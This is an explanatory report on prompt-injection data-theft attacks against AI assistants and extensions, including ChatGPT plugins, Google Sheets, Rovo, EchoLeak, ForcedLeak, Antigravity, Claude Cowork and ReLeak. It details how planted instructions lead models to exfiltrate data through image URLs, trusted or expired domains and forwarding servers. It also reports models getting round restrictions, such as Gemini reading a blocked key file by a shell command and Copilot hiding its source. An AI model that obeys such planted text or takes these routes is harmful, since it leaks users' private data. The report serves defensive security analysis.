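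This describes the Bard attack better than SQL injection does. Bard had access to the victim's conversation and the attacker did not, but the attacker's document got Bard to use that access for the attacker. It also explains how the theft could succeed even though every permission check worked. Databases have the same problem, and parameterised queries don't solve it. OWASP warns that an attacker can often replace one legitimate value with another that the application is allowed to look up but the attacker isn't. Bard's picture-upload flaw, in which Google's servers did not check who owned an identifier, was an example.

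David C considers a language model more vulnerable than Hardy's compiler because it is "inherently confusable". This view has some merit. One part of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model doesn't have separate parts for the user's wishes and a document's instructions. When it produces a command to search someone's mail, nothing in the command reliably shows whose text prompted it.

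### No cure, or none inside the model?

David C concludes from this that the risk "can't be mitigated" and that the most anyone can do is make attacks less likely or less harmful. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, because it covers only what happens inside the language model. An assistant also contains ordinary software, which can stop the model's output from being carried out.

The same article recommends using that software. It says designers should concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary program code enforces whatever the model outputs. It also quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would then lose the ability to send mail or search private files. This is close to Hardy's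 remedy, applied to the whole assistant at once. The software only has to track what the model has read, not which sentence prompted which command. The Centre had made a similar suggestion in 2023 in Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, which proposed putting a rules-based system on top of a model to block damaging actions.

The impossibility theorem from Pant and colleagues exempts systems in which a separate program decides whether a tool may run, as well as models built to process trusted and untrusted text in separate channels. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) defends the SQL analogy on similar grounds. It argues that a change of architecture solved SQL injection when cleaning the input had not, and that prompt injection probably needs the same kind of change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose contributors include researchers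 from Google, Nvidia and several American universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model. It recommends enforcing limits from outside the model, as an operating system does with an unknown program.

For data theft, the comparison with SQL injection is more hopeful than David C suggests, because ordinary code can block the channels through which data would leave, even when a planted instruction has taken over the model.

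Separating instructions from data restricts an assistant much more than a database, however. Parameterised queries don't limit honest users, because no honest username needs to work as a command, but assistants often need to take instructions from what they read. A user may ask one to follow the steps in a setup guide, and many assistants learn how to use a tool from a description written by the tool's maker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web page that loads new program code while it runs, which browsers permit within limits. Unlike a browser, which can usually identify the source of a script, an assistant often can't identify the source of an instruction.

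Outside limits don't help much with David C's own example either. The recruiter's model has to read the CV because its task is to judge it, and the harm is the judgement itself. Even if software stopped the model from sending email, opening files or contacting any server, the candidate would still get the interview unless a person also read the CV.

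## What do third-party plugins and extensions add to the risk?

Google wrote both Bard and the extensions that connected it to Gmail and Drive, so it could review the code and fix any problems itself. Many other extensions are written by third parties, such as a travel site or an individual programmer, who run them on their own servers. The assistant's maker lists these extensions in a store, and users turn them on. A planted instruction works the same way as it did on Bard, but it can come from more places and reach more accounts, and no single company controls every part of the system.

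### How a ChatGPT plugin worked

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how they worked. The developer supplied two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model, and a list of the requests that the developer's server could answer. When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT's software added the description for the model to the context. The model then decided, based on each question, whether to call the plugin and what information to send. The developer's server handled the request and sent back text, which also went into the context.

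The developer therefore wrote part of the model's context, both in the plugin's description and in every reply. If the plugin fetched web pages or mail, its replies could also contain text written by strangers. The developer also received whatever the model sent to the plugin, which could include details that were not in the user's question, such as the user's country.

Some plugins also needed access to the user's account on another service, such as GitHub. The user signed in and allowed the plugin to act there, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without learning the password. Techzine's *ChatGPT plugins leak sensitive data* quotes the security company Salt Security, which pointed out that users were allowing ChatGPT to send their data to an outside website and the plugin to open their private accounts. Both permissions applied whether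 the user or a planted instruction had prompted the model to use them.

OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed. But the code stayed on the developer's server, where the developer could alter it without another review.

### One plugin sets off another

Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT read a web page while he was using a plugin from the travel company Expedia. Text on the page made ChatGPT start a flight search through the plugin without asking him. An unwanted flight search does little harm, so he looked for a more powerful plugin.

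Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes a May 2023 demonstration that used a plugin from Zapier, a service that links other services together. The demonstration used this plugin because it could read a user's mail, Drive files and Slack messages. The victim asks ChatGPT to open a web page using WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites. ChatGPT follows an instruction planted in the page, uses the Zapier plugin to fetch the victim's latest email, and summarises the email in 20 words. It then has WebPilot open a web address that contains the summary, and the attacker reads the summary in the server's records. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called the attack the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen.

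The danger came from using WebPilot and Zapier's plugin in the same conversation. WebPilot brought in untrusted content and provided a way to send data out, while Zapier supplied the private data. A reviewer looking at WebPilot alone would have seen a harmless page reader with no access to the mailbox, and Zapier's plugin did what its users had authorised.

Rehberger named the attack *Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another system, such as the visitor's home router. Both are cases of the confused deputy. Zapier responded promptly by requiring the user to confirm such actions and checking that the confirmation came from the user. Rehberger explained that a plain confirmation link in the chat would have been useless, since a planted instruction could tell ChatGPT to open it.

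Zapier could fix only its own plugin. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted in users' names. OpenAI had by then adopted a rule that it would reject plugins that took actions without the user's confirmation. Rehberger tried a few of the 51 and found more that acted without confirmation. He didn't test enough to estimate what share were vulnerable, but those he found showed that OpenAI was not enforcing the rule consistently. He had also written to OpenAI at least four times with little result, and some plugin developers never answered his emails.

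One of these plugins, Chat with Code, managed a user's GitHub account. Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could make the plugin change all of the user's private code repositories to public. The attacker could then download the code directly, without needing an image or web address to carry it out. Any action that changes who can see data may give an attacker a way to steal it.

### What 268 plugins could do

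While Rehberger looked for plugins he could exploit, Iqbal and colleagues tried to assess the whole platform. They listed what plugins, users and ChatGPT could each do and how each might harm the others. They then read the descriptions and specifications of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, plus a few later ones. If a plugin looked capable of a listed attack, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. As they went, they added attacks they had missed and revised the list where an attack proved infeasible.

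The attacks fall into groups by who is involved: plugins and users, plugins and the platform, or plugins and other plugins. The table lists the categories most relevant to data theft.

| What a plugin might do | Plugins with the capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collect users' data | 35 | PDF Exporter received the text of conversations, which in the test included login details |
| Take over a user's account elsewhere | 27 | The store listed two copies of Upskillr, from different developers |
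| Take over a user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for the password or private key to a user's server |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO changed the language of ChatGPT's answers |
| Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Jio answered when the user had asked for Tira |
| Take all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use it for every travel question |

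These numbers measure what the plugins were capable of doing. The researchers did not catch any of these developers stealing data, and some of the behavior was what users wanted. For example, one plugin turns a conversation into a PDF, so it has to receive the conversation. But its privacy policy said that it collected no personal information, and the researchers found nothing in its specification that would keep such information out. Another plugin, Reflect Notes, advertised end-to-end encryption, but the researchers saw it receive conversations unencrypted.

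AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, is the most telling example, though its effect was mild. Its description told ChatGPT to answer in English. When the researchers enabled the plugin and asked in Urdu for a description of a shoe, ChatGPT replied in English without calling the plugin. A malicious developer could have put a different instruction in the same place, and it would have applied as soon as the user enabled the plugin, with no document or web page needed.

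OpenAI thanked Iqbal and colleagues but decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues also put users and plugins at risk. At least one plugin's maker had already reported a problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not fixed it.

Plugins also had more conventional security flaws that let attackers bypass the user's consent. SecurityWeek reported that Salt Security had found a way to install a malicious plugin on someone's ChatGPT account by getting them to click a link. The victim never saw a request to confirm the installation, and the attacker could then receive the messages the victim typed.

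### What replaced plugins

OpenAI closed the plugin programme in early 2024. Zapier told customers that they could not start new conversations with its plugin from 19 March, and that existing ones would stop working on 9 April. OpenAI kept much of the design in "actions", which developers could build into customised versions of ChatGPT. It later offered "connectors" to outside services, which were renamed "apps" on 17 December 2025, according to Drio's *What Are ChatGPT Apps?* OpenAI has since used the word "plugin" for something else. In its *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a plugin is a package that can contain apps, written instructions for particular tasks, or both.

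Other companies still run many of the servers. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) warns that OpenAI does not control what a developer's server stores or for how long, and that organisations should treat anything sent there as shared outside the organisation. OpenAI does not vet the custom apps that an organisation adds. It does keep login tokens out of the model's context, so a planted instruction cannot get the model to reveal one. However, the model can still use the access that a token gives, and Rehberger needed only that access.

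Users and administrators can now choose whether ChatGPT asks for approval every time, asks only before making changes, or proceeds without asking when it considers an action low-risk. For some apps, they can also let it perform every available action without asking. These settings don't change what an app can access.

The middle setting, which lets an app read freely but not make changes, still allows data theft. It protects against a planted instruction that would delete a file or send an email, but an app can leak data without changing anything in the user's account. In Rehberger's demonstration, WebPilot leaked data just by reading web pages.

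Approval matters more when the user isn't present. ChatGPT can run a task whenever a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, so a stranger may be able to trigger the task by messaging the user. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user responds.

### ChatGPT for Google Sheets: the approval covered edits

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI released a third-party extension for Google Sheets that puts ChatGPT in a panel beside the spreadsheet. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* appeared on 27 May, less than a month after the launch, when people had downloaded the extension more than 185,000 times. PromptArmor sells monitoring of other companies' AI products, so it has an interest in such findings, but it published screenshots of each stage of the attack and of the stolen data on its server.

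In the demonstration, a user is working on a company's internal financial model and imports a sheet of outside data that contains a planted instruction in white text. When the user asks ChatGPT to help combine the new data with the model, ChatGPT runs a script that the attacker controls. The script sends the financial model to the attacker's server. It also finds a link in the model to a budgeting workbook and steals that workbook, then searches the stolen data for more links and ends up with 12 workbooks.

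The Bard attack had sent out 20 words of a conversation. This attack stole much more data because the planted instruction only had to work once. After that, an ordinary script used the extension's permissions to steal data without any further output from the model. Pressing the stop button in the ChatGPT panel did not stop a script that was already running.

The attack worked even with "Apply edits automatically" turned off, a setting that determined whether ChatGPT needed approval before acting. PromptArmor does not explain why. Part of the reason is probably that copying a workbook is not an edit, but that can't be the full explanation, since PromptArmor says the same scripts could also edit workbooks. More likely, the extension asked for approval only when ChatGPT used its normal editing function, and the script made its changes by calling Google's functions directly.

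Readers of the report noticed that the user in the demonstration told ChatGPT to follow a step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. This made the attack easier, so the demonstration is weaker evidence about a user who only asks for a summary. The request is still an ordinary one, since people do receive spreadsheets with instructions for using them, and following a workflow doesn't imply consent to send out a dozen files.

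PromptArmor had reported the flaw on 8 May and followed up twice, but received only an automated reply. After publication, a member of OpenAI's security team wrote that the company's disclosure process had missed the report. The team member said OpenAI had now removed the model's ability to write code for Apps Script, the Google service Rehberger had used to collect data from Bard. This change should eliminate the risk, they said, and OpenAI would also review similar features elsewhere. This is a good fix for this attack because it removes a capability.

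The extension's permissions may have changed as well. Its Google Workspace Marketplace page, last modified on 31 May, lists permission to access spreadsheets in which the user has installed it. A script with such a narrow permission should not have been able to follow links into other workbooks, so the earlier permission was probably wider. OpenAI's reply did not mention a change.

PromptArmor also complained that OpenAI's documentation did not tell users that the model could run privileged scripts or that a planted instruction could manipulate it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* still did not mention planted instructions. It advised people to check formulas and to duplicate important files before letting ChatGPT work on them, but a duplicate only helps people recover a file the assistant has damaged and does not prevent data theft.

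### Atlassian Rovo: the restriction covered searching

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across both and can connect to services from other companies, including Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack. An organisation that worries about data leaving through the web can turn off Rovo's web search for everyone.

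PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows data being stolen with that setting off. The victim uploads a file that appears to be a guide to managing a task backlog, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. An instruction planted in the file makes Rovo gather tickets and Confluence documents, add their contents to a URL on the attacker's website, and open that URL. Rovo does all of this without asking for approval. A user who returned to the chat later would see suggestions for organising the tickets and no trace of the theft.

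The restriction failed because Rovo used separate tools to search the web and to open pages, and turning off web search removed only the search tool. An attacker who already knows the address doesn't need that tool. Rovo also had no check to stop it from opening an address the model had just composed. PromptArmor notes that Rovo displayed Markdown images too, the route used against Bard.

An administrator could easily have misread the "web search" setting. It is named after a feature that users see, and most people would assume that turning it off keeps the assistant off the web. The setting may have worked as Atlassian's programmers intended without doing what customers wanted. Rovo's connections to other services increased the potential harm. According to PromptArmor, the attack could take any data that Rovo could reach through them.

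PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the company and assigned a case number but did not respond to later messages, and the attack still worked when PromptArmor published on 5 August. Another security company, Varonis, had independently found a different way to attack Rovo. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that gave Rovo the attacker's instructions directly when a signed-in user clicked it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the route Varonis found was confirmed closed, but it could not confirm a later fix for the one PromptArmor found.

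### What each party can control

Users decide which extensions to connect and which accounts to give them, and the combination matters most. If the product allows it, someone who wants help with strangers' web pages can get it in a conversation where the assistant can't access their mail. Disconnecting an unused extension is safer than setting it to ask for approval more often, because only disconnecting it removes its access. Approval requests help when they show what will be sent and where, since the extension's name alone gives the user little to judge by. Rehberger suggested letting users see, and perhaps edit, the data before it is sent.

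In a company, administrators make many of these choices. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* separates who may use an app, what the app may do, and when ChatGPT must ask before acting. It advises testing a permitted item and a restricted one after changing a policy. To check whether Rovo could still open web pages, an administrator would have had to turn off web search and then ask Rovo to open one. Some controls are broad. For example, the switch that disables ChatGPT for Google Sheets also disables it for Excel.

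Extension makers decide how much access to ask for and how to handle an assistant's requests. Zapier set a good example when it stopped assuming that a request from ChatGPT reflected what the user wanted, and checked with the user through a route that ChatGPT could not operate. Makers can also leave out capabilities that few users need, as OpenAI did with scripts after the attack on Google Sheets.

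Only the platform's owner can see all the extensions in a conversation and control how they interact. OpenAI now lets enterprise administrators limit the values a model may pass to a tool. An administrator can, for example, restrict an email tool to addresses within the company. Ordinary code enforces these limits. OpenAI can also shut down an app it suspects is malicious.

Iqbal and colleagues recommended running each plugin in isolation and letting data pass between plugins only under defined rules, much as browsers separate one website from another. Rehberger also wanted to stop plugins from calling each other by default. Either change would have stopped the web page that WebPilot read from reaching the mailbox connected to Zapier. It would also make assistants less convenient, since people connect several services so that the assistant can use information from one in another. A user who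 asked ChatGPT to read a conference website and then put the dates in their calendar would have to approve the transfer.

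## Which other assistants have leaked data in this way?

Since 2023, researchers have demonstrated thefts like the one from Bard on assistants from Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Four questions apply to each case: how the attacker's text got in, what private data the assistant could reach, how the data got out, and what the company fixed. The cases are most alike in how the data got out. Repeatedly, a product sent its output only to trusted destinations, but an outsider could use one of them.

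### Google's later products

NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, answers questions about files that the user uploads. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, Rehberger's account from April 2024, describes an attack that uses an uploaded customer list. One customer has planted an instruction in her own description, which many services let customers edit. When the list's owner asks NotebookLM about her, the answer includes an image whose address contains the email address and code of the customer in the row above. The browser requests the image, which sends the data to Rehberger's server.

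Rehberger then uploaded a second file containing internal sales figures. The instruction in the customer list also made NotebookLM send out the figures for the United States and Germany. The Bard demonstration had leaked only the conversation, but this one let someone who controlled one field of one record get data out of a different file. The instruction specified which figures to send, however, and a real outsider would have had to guess what the other file held.

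NotebookLM loaded images from any site, so Rehberger didn't need to find a gap in an allow-list. He reported the flaw to Google on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed it but still hadn't fixed it when he published his findings 132 days later. The NotebookLM team then contacted him, and Google had fixed the flaw by 19 April 2024.

The Bard attack did not show whether a stranger could get a document in front of someone else's assistant just by sharing it. Martin and Yeung (2024) of HiddenLayer, in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, tested this on the version of Gemini that Google builds into Gmail, Slides and Drive. They planted an instruction in a document, shared the document with a second account, and from that account asked Gemini to summarise a document about bananas. Gemini correctly reported that the account held no such document, but suggested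 summarising the shared one. After the researchers gave the shared document a title that mentioned bananas, Gemini retrieved it and followed the instruction.

An attacker could therefore deliver the planted instructions by sharing a document, at least when the user asked about the subject in its title. The researchers controlled both accounts and chose the question, so their test showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

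Martin and Yeung did not steal any data. An instruction they planted in Drive made Gemini replace its summary with a poem built around the lyrics of a pop song. Another, in Gmail, made Gemini warn the user that their password had been stolen and direct them to a fake reset page. Google closed the reports as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", the same answer it had given Rehberger about the writing feature in Google Docs. That answer is hard to defend for the Gmail example, because someone who collects a password from a fake reset page can read the whole mailbox without further help from Gemini.

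Noma Security, a company that specialises in AI products, found a way to steal data through Google's corporate tools. Its attack, GeminiJack, affected Gemini Enterprise, an assistant for businesses, and Vertex AI Search, a service for building search tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma discovered the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day. An attacker could plant the instruction in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. According to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the instruction took effect when an employee ran a routine search, putting all accessible emails, calendars and documents at risk.

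SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes the attack as needing no user interaction. Strictly, someone had to run a search, but people who use a search assistant will do that anyway. Noma blamed "an architectural weakness", which fairly describes how the attack got in, because a company's search tool is of little use if it ignores everything that outsiders send. Google had fixed the flaw by 11 December, when *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) covered the case.

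### EchoLeak and the four safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files, internal websites and chat messages. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, used one email to get data out. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if they had never opened the email or clicked anything.

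Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past each one:

1. **The classifier.** Microsoft screened incoming text for planted instructions before it reached the model. The researchers' email read like ordinary guidance to an employee and did not mention AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. **Link removal.** Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, however, and the filter did not recognise them all. The same gap applied to images.
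3. **The content security policy.** The user's browser would load images only from listed domains. One of them belonged to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting product, and a service there would fetch any web page on a visitor's behalf. The browser sent its request to Microsoft, as the policy required, and Microsoft's server passed the stolen text on to the attacker's.
4. **References.** Copilot normally lists the documents behind an answer. The planted instruction told it to leave out the email, so the victim had no obvious clue to what had happened.

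The image policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, compared with eight in Bard's. The researchers first found a way through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a way through the Teams service, which needed no invitation. On Bard, an attacker had run their own program at a trusted address, whereas in EchoLeak every program at the trusted address was Microsoft's, and one of them forwarded whatever it received.

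Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files it had fetched for the answer. The attacker didn't need to know what data the company had, because the instruction had the model choose the most sensitive item. Aim Labs wrote the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on a range of workplace subjects. This worked in its tests, but Aim Labs didn't report how often.

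Ravia argues that a model should not let an email from outside the organisation direct it to internal data, and calls a breach of this rule an "LLM scope violation". In effect, the attacker's email makes Copilot a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access. The idea is useful because it describes the attack by the data the text tries to reach, whereas Microsoft's classifier had to judge the text by its wording. Aim Security also sold a product based on the idea.

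Willison (2025) wrote on 11 June that Aim Labs had reported the attack in January and that Microsoft had since rolled out a fix. Aim Labs said company administrators had no setting that would have stopped the attack, and Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers. The flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the EchoLeak attack the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to take data from an AI system in real use. That claim is too strong if a researcher's demonstration counts, because Rehberger had taken data from the live version of Bard nearly two years earlier. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or severely limited what could leak. On that description, EchoLeak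 was a real advance. Willison was less impressed and called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Trusted domains that strangers could use

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and sales, and its assistant, Agentforce, answers employees' questions about those records. Companies can also put a Salesforce form on their public websites, where a potential customer, or "lead", or anyone else can enter contact details and a description of what they want. In ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma Security published in September 2025, the attacker writes the planted instruction in the description. The instruction stays in the database until an employee asks Agentforce about that lead, a delay similar to that in stored SQL injection.

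Agentforce carries out both the employee's request and the hidden one, looks up other leads, and writes the results into the address of an image (The Hacker News, 2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists contact details, sales plans, internal communications and historical records among the data at risk. In the published demonstration, Noma took leads' email addresses.

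Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the browser from loading the image, but the policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy the domain for about $5, and Noma bought it and received the data there. The domain may have been safe when Salesforce added it to the policy, but it became dangerous when the registration lapsed.

Salesforce corrected the list and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, re-secured the expired domain. It also introduced Trusted URLs, a feature that restricts which addresses Agentforce can put in its output, for both links and images.

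The Superhuman leak of January 2026 shows that a company may have little control over an address it trusts. The stolen emails were collected by a Google form on a domain that Superhuman's policy allowed, but Superhuman had no say over which services Google offered there.

Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool, had a built-in browser limited to listed sites, but the default list included a more obviously unsuitable entry, a public site that exists to record the requests people send to it. Programmers use such sites for testing, and an attacker can open a page there and read what arrives. Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, summarises an attack using this site that PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025. A programmer has Antigravity consult an online guide to connecting two pieces of software, and the page contains a planted instruction in type one pixel high. Gemini,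 the model behind the tool, collects some of the programmer's code and the keys to a cloud account, then has the browser open an address on the recording site that contains them.

Antigravity had a second restriction, which also failed. By default, it would not open files that the programmer had marked to be kept out of shared code, including the one with the keys. When the file-reading tool was blocked, Gemini ran a system command that displayed the file's contents. Like the web-search setting in Atlassian's Rovo, the restriction covered only one tool, and the model had another that did the same job. At the time, Google listed data theft through planted instructions among Antigravity's known issues and said it was working on them.

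In January 2026 PromptArmor found that a planted instruction could make Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product in which Claude works with the user's files, send those files to an attacker. Cowork by default allowed outgoing traffic only to certain domains, including that of Anthropic's API, the service through which programmers use its models. The API also lets customers store files. PromptArmor's instruction supplied the key to the attacker's API account. Claude used the key to upload the files it could see to that account, where the attacker could download them.

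Anthropic owned this domain and knew what ran on it. The service there stored the files for a customer, who was the attacker, and no program on the domain forwarded anything to another site. A list of allowed domains specifies which companies can receive data but not which accounts, so even a perfectly maintained list would have permitted the upload. Stopping it would have required a rule about whose key Claude could use. Willison's post, published the week of the demonstration, does not mention a fix.

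### Ways out that no list covered

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data through email rather than through a trusted domain. Its agents could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. These messages could contain images from outside websites, and when the user opened a message, loading the images sent data to those sites. An agent could therefore leak data to an attacker it could not contact directly.

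An image address can hold only a little text, but that was enough to expose whole files because OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service, can create download links that work without signing in. If the planted instruction got the agent to put such a link in the message, the attacker could download the file. Willison described the attack on 26 May 2026 and again did not mention a fix.

Browsers with built-in assistants have an even more obvious way to send data out, since they are made to open web pages. In October 2025 the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, published attacks on two of them. Perplexity's Comet lets users ask about screenshots. When Brave took a screenshot of a page containing text too faint for a person to notice, Comet followed the instruction in that text. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and opened a web address that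 included the email address. The attack on the other browser, Fellou, required only telling it to visit the attacker's page. Fellou then opened the user's Gmail and sent the subject of the latest message to the attacker's site.

Neither attack had to bypass an allow-list. Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether either company had fixed the flaw, and said he was deeply sceptical of the whole product category because such attacks were so easy to demonstrate.

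Attackers can also reach tools that never read mail or browse the web directly. In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated this with Cursor, a programming tool. Many companies connect their support inbox to Jira, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a task for the engineers. Zenity planted its instruction in such an email. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the resulting task, Cursor would, at least some of the time, search the developer's files for an access token and send it out in a web address. The company behind Cursor replied that this was a known issue and recommended connecting it only to trusted content. Developers would have found that advice difficult to follow, because the Jira tasks came from their own company's system and nothing marked the ones a stranger had written.

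### ReLeak: the same product, eighteen months later

The researchers who found EchoLeak studied Microsoft 365 Copilot again in 2026. Cato Networks had bought their company by then, and they now work as Cato AI Labs. On 3 December they published three more zero-click data thefts, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak.

The attacks started the same way as before. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the attacker sends an email that the victim never opens. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instruction planted in it. Microsoft's defences against planted instructions did not block any of the three attacks. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Faisal and Antipov, 2026), a Russian report whose title means "You don't even need to open the email",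 describes the three ways the data was sent out.

Copilot wrote an image address containing confidential data. The victim's browser requested the image from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's servers passed the data to an outside server. EchoLeak worked the same way but used Teams instead of Bing. The image policy that Ravia reproduced in 2025 already included Bing.

Microsoft also had a more recent warning in June 2026, when Varonis published SearchLeak, another attack on Copilot that sent data out through Bing. SearchLeak started when the victim clicked a link containing the attacker's instructions, so it did not involve a planted document. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and one-time sign-in codes among the data the attack could take. TechRadar calls the Bing flaw *server-side request forgery*, the established term for getting a server to contact an address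 the attacker chooses. Microsoft patched SearchLeak that month. Antipov calls ReLeak's channel similar, so the June patch evidently did not close every route through Bing.

Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the company's storage. The planted instruction made it create one with a link that contained confidential data. Microsoft's servers contacted the link's address while processing the new file in the background, and this sent the data out. In tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the document. A content security policy did not prevent it because the request came from Microsoft's servers rather than the user's browser.

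Copilot can write programs and run them in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate them from everything else. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox, but the researchers broke this isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft first rated the flaw's severity 7.4 out of 10, then raised it to 8.6.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no victims. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the sandbox, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

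Cato's researchers used AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. Finding a route for EchoLeak to send data out had taken what Ravia called "tedious digging" through Microsoft's services. If agents can do much of that work, an obscure flaw in a long list of trusted services is easier to find than it used to be.

Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits from this claim, but the record mostly supports it. An email from a stranger could still take control of Copilot's answer. Two of the three ways of getting data out also relied on features that make Copilot more useful, creating files and running code, and each such feature has to be secured separately. The Next Web, writing about SearchLeak, pointed out that the flaws prompt injection exploits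 to get data out are often ones that web developers have known about for years.

### Why trusted destinations keep failing

As on Bard, the software that enforced these allow-lists generally did its job. But a list of domains records who owns an address, and a thief only needs to be able to read what arrives there. In the published cases, strangers gained that ability in four ways:

- They published something of their own at the trusted address. Rehberger did this with a script on a Google domain, the attack on Superhuman with a Google form, and the attack on Antigravity with a page on a public logging site.
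- They bought the address, as Noma did with Salesforce's expired domain.
- They held an account with the service, as in the attack on Claude Cowork.
- They found a server at the trusted address that forwarded requests, such as the Teams service in EchoLeak and Bing in ReLeak.

Companies mostly write lists of allowed domains to make a product work. Many entries in Microsoft's policy are servers for icons and other page elements, and whoever added them was probably thinking about what the page had to load. It is harder to tell whether a request to the same server could carry data to somebody else, because that means examining every service under the domain and checking again whenever the owner adds one. Willison, discussing a list that developers can set for one of Anthropic's tools, called choosing domains that cannot leak data "a tricky proposition".

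The successful attacks suggest that allow-lists make data theft harder. NotebookLM had no allow-list for images, so Rehberger could use his own server. The EchoLeak researchers had to search Microsoft's services for a way around the list, and the first one they found needed the victim's cooperation. Nobody can calculate from these reports how often an allow-list stops an attack, because researchers publish the attacks that work.

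Several of the leaks would have happened even if the lists had been flawless. ReLeak's generated files and broken sandbox bypassed the browser's policy, and Copilot Cowork passed the data to a mail program with looser rules. In another variation, in 2026, a researcher got data out of Anthropic's Claude through its choice of which links to open.

### The cases compared

The table gives the four answers for each case and shows whether the data left through an allow-listed destination. All dates are publication dates.

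| Case | How the text got in | Data in reach | How the data got out | Allow-list failure? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM, April 2024 | A record in an uploaded file | Other records and other uploaded files | Image from any site | No | Fix in April 2024 |
| Gemini for Workspace, September 2024 | Email, slides or a shared document | Mail and Drive files | No theft shown | No | Google declined to fix it |
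| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Anything in Copilot's context | Image, forwarded by a Teams service | Yes | Fix by June 2025 |
| Cursor, August 2025 | Support email turned into a Jira task | Access tokens in the developer's files | Web address opened by Cursor | No | Advice to use trusted sources |
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Public web form | Customer and sales records | Image from an expired domain | Yes | Corrected list and a new check on addresses |
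| Comet and Fellou, October 2025 | Screenshot or web page | Accounts open in the browser | Web address opened by the browser | No | Unclear |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Web page | Code and cloud keys | Public logging site | Yes | Google said it was working on it |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Email, invitation or shared document | Mail, calendars and documents | Noma blamed the product's architecture | Not established | Fix by December 2025 |
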